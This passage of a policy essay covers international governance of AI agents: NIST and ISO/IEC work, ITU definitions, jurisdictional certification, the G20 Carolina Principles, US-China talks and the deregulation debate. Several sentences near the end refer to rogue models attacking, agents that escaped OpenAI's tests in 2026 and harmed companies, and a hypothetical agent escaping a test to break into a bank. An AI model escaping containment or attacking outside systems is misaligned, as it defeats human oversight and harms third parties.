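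- November: a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them went out for comment until 18 December, according to NIST (2026).

(The "SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The centre that runs the initiative, formerly CAISI, has become CAISSI, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows.)

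After ten months, American companies have advice, a draft vocabulary and some design principles, all voluntary. The identity project will first help large employers keep track of their own agents. It doesn't aim to identify and manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Outside agents are the case that matters most for arbitrage, as when the supplier in Munich gets an order from a Marshall Islands company's agent.

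### ISO, IEC and the government institutes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies. More than 35 of them, including those of the United States and China, attended its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Singapore proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). SC 42 resolutions from October 2024, published by India's standards body, BIS, mention a separate project on logging events in AI systems. Both projects would be useful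 for agents, but neither is specifically about them.

SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, met in São Paulo in May 2026. Its list of main outcomes includes work on the metaverse, 3D printing and resource-efficient software, but nothing on agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). A list of highlights can omit a lot, so this shows only that agents weren't a priority at that level.

Several projects at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, use inconsistent terms for agents, so it has started a list of definitions, ITU's *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks*. The list is due in the third quarter of 2027, about when the EU's high-risk duties begin. Four of the six organisations that support the project are Chinese. In December 2025 another ITU group notified SC 42 of a planned survey of trust frameworks for agents, in ITU's *LS/o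 on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025).

Governments' own AI institutes move faster because they don't have to agree on a text. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, which includes the United States but not China. In 2025 several of the institutes jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. They mainly wanted to improve the tests, because small choices in how a tester sets up an agent can change its score. Governments will need this work if they are to accept one another's test results, but nobody has to pass the tests.

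Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, a political scientist, found in 2023 that standards bodies produced technical AI standards fairly readily, with American and Chinese experts working together, while governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. She attributed the difference to who takes part, what they discuss and the strategic situation they face. The pattern still broadly holds, as MCP's quick spread suggests, but how much a standard demands is now a better predictor of its success than whether it is technical or ethical. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, which was easy because it obliged them to do very little. SC 42 may well agree on a method of testing, which is a technical matter, without any government requiring companies to use it.

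### How a voluntary standard acquires force

A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid, most directly when a law refers to it. The EU's AI Act refers to harmonised standards, so the delay in those standards could hold up the act's high-risk duties. Colorado's 2024 act gave companies a defence if they followed NIST's risk-management framework or an ISO standard and corrected a violation they had found themselves. The act's repeal removed that incentive, although neither standard had changed.

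Governments also buy a lot of software. A health ministry could refuse to buy any booking agent that doesn't keep logs in a standard format, and a provider that builds this logging for the ministry will probably include it for other customers. This requires no new law, and a foreign provider can avoid the requirement only by giving up the contract.

Insurers have a long history of enforcing standards. Lloyd's Register, the oldest society that certifies ships, began in 1760 to tell London's insurers which ships were sound. An insurer could likewise charge less to cover an agent that asks for approval before making a payment. However, unless customers or the law require insurance, a thinly funded company has little reason to buy it, because the company can go bankrupt instead of paying for damage.

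The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires members to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily. An international standard for agents would therefore help protect governments that adopt it from trade complaints, but if the standard were weak, any government that required more would be open to them. The agreement covers only goods, though, and an agent that a company provides over the internet may count as a service, which falls under other rules.

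All four methods work better in big markets, which providers are less willing to leave.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a way around this in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Under their plan small countries would share in the bargaining power of large ones. It works in five steps:

1. Governments set up an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards for how a country should oversee civilian AI.
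2. The organisation examines countries and certifies those whose laws and regulators meet the standards. It doesn't certify companies or products.
3. Each certified country then supervises the companies in its own territory.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones.
5. They also withhold inputs, such as specialised chips, from uncertified countries.

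In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, co-author Harack (2024) names three models for the plan: the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which grades countries on how well they combat money laundering. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Harack says this reverses the usual enforcement problem, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. The plan doesn't require a treaty, and it leaves out military AI, on which agreement would be slower.

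Like port inspection, the plan takes away the reward for lax rules. If the Marshall Islands had no certificate, the shop in Hamburg couldn't legally buy its agent from the Marshall Islands company, and if the United States were a member, the developer in California couldn't supply the model. The Marshall Islands government would have to weigh its registration fees against the loss of nearly every customer its AI companies have.

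The threat of exclusion works only if the excluded country would lose more in trade than it saves by staying lax, and members would lose less by excluding it than they would from the harm its agents do. If uncertified agents from a small haven did members 1 unit of harm a year and the haven's products were worth 0.1 to them, members should refuse the products. But if American agents did 3 units of harm and American AI were worth 10, refusing it would leave members 7 units worse off, and the US government would know they were unlikely to carry out the threat.

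The strong version only partly addresses this. A law that automatically bars uncertified AI makes the threat more credible, but it may also discourage governments from joining. A government that expects the United States to stay out will see that joining commits it to giving up American models.

Events in 2026 suggest that the United States has more power to withhold AI than Europe does. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (The Star, 2026) notes that the American order against Anthropic in June cut off close European allies. Europe has no comparable product to withhold in return. China is hard to coerce because its developers have kept releasing strong models, even though the United States has for years kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. Beijing would probably also see certification as a political weapon. Shortly before the G20 meeting,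 an account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology.

Switzerland and Brazil changed their banking rules in response to the Basel Committee's grades, but the EU did not. An international AI organisation would probably also be effective at disciplining small havens but not large powers.

The import ban would be hard to apply even against small havens. Customs officers can recognise an agent sold under its own name, but they can't easily tell whether an uncertified agent wrote part of the software in a washing machine. More products will depend on AI as more companies use it for ordinary work. A model that its developer uses only internally never crosses a border. A narrower ban on agents and models themselves would cover less, but officials could enforce it.

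### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

The American government has been urging other countries to regulate less. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 1 September 2026 that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. An organisation that certifies countries would be such a body. On 2 September, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and the EU, unanimously adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026).

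Bloomberg's account, which The Star carried, describes the principles as telling countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that governments which signed up would be agreeing not to write entirely new regulatory systems for AI, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. The adopted text is milder and has no clause about new bodies. Ministers agreed to:

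- apply existing rules for each sector to new technologies "where appropriate";
- aim new regulation at gaps that existing law can't adequately cover;
- take account of what people lose when a technology arrives late;
- promote standards that set a required result and leave the method open, including international ones.

The G20 members also agreed that each should develop its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies. So the EU can say that its AI Act fills a gap, and China can keep requiring companies to file their algorithms. Howard Lutnick, the U.S. commerce secretary, called the agreement "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The agreement was easy to reach because the principles aren't binding and don't require any member to repeal anything.

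The G20 dispute looks partly like a case of pressure from a stronger government. Washington made a demand while already using tariffs and other measures to push the EU to relax its digital rules. But the concession doesn't match the demand well, because the text omits Washington's central request. The principles may matter more in countries that have no AI law yet, where a minister who doesn't want to write one can now cite a G20 agreement.

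At the same meeting, the ministers adopted a separate statement that is more troubling for safety standards. In it, they affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" (G20, 2026). Consumers will reject agents that lose their money. But in the payment example, they have no reason to care about the half of the damage that falls on other people, so their choices would remove a check worth keeping.

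Participants at the meeting disagreed, even those from AI companies. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, urged them to set up safety testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that recent attacks by rogue models would require governments to coordinate, but admitted that agreement among so many countries wasn't easy. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their December summit in Florida.

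### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would do more than any G20 text, because the two countries are home to most of the leading developers and neither could be forced into a certification scheme. Axios reported that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

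Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

The incident channel is the most likely of these to last, because both governments gain from keeping it open. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, both would want Beijing to learn quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Guardrails on what developers may build or release would be less likely to last, because each government could gain by quietly breaking them. Each would need some way to check on the other's laboratories, and neither has announced one.

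### Does restraint hand the lead to a rival?

In Washington, the most common objection to safety standards is that China won't follow them. The argument is that if American developers spend three months on tests while Chinese developers spend none, the United States may fall behind in a technology that decides wars and is used to spy on enemies, and China will then set the rules for everybody. Vice-President Vance warned in a 2025 speech in Paris that authoritarian governments had used AI for military and intelligence purposes. A country that accepts this argument will refuse even a standard it likes unless it is sure its rival will comply.

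In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri agrees that deregulation should be judged by national security, but argues that it fails by that standard. Abiri rejects all three assumptions on which the argument for deregulation depends.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri disputes this by pointing to the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. If leads are short, a government would be giving up safety permanently for a temporary gain. But even a short lead could matter if a developer used its best model to build the next one faster than its rivals could copy the last. Abiri's reply is weakest in that case, which is also the one that worries security officials most.

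The second assumption is that rules slow developers down. Abiri says that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and notes that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry. Research on those standards has generally found small effects on competitiveness, consistent with evidence that factories seldom move to escape them. But an average across industries is weak evidence about any particular rule. For example, a ban on releasing a model until outsiders have tested it would certainly delay its release.

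The third is that a country without rules is safer from its enemies. Abiri expects the opposite. In the near term, unregulated AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier. Later, it could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long run countries may race to deploy systems they can't control. American rules would reduce accidents at home even if they didn't restrain Chinese laboratories, and the companies harmed by the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026 were outside China.

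Abiri's argument supports two conflicting conclusions about whether countries need an agreement. If deregulation makes a country less safe whatever its rival does, each government should regulate for its own sake, and no treaty is necessary. But the phrase "mutually assured deregulation" suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which telling governments not to race won't help and they need a way to verify each other's restraint. Whether a treaty is necessary probably depends on the harm. A country suffers most of the damage when its own agents empty its citizens' bank accounts, but it shares the damage from an engineered disease with the whole world.

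The fear of falling behind also applies much more to some safety requirements than to others. A release test or a limit on training can delay a leading developer's next model, but a rule that a shop's AI purchasing agent must keep a log, have a stop button and ask before making a large payment does not delay anyone's research. Governments could agree on such rules, or adopt them alone, without settling which country is ahead in AI.
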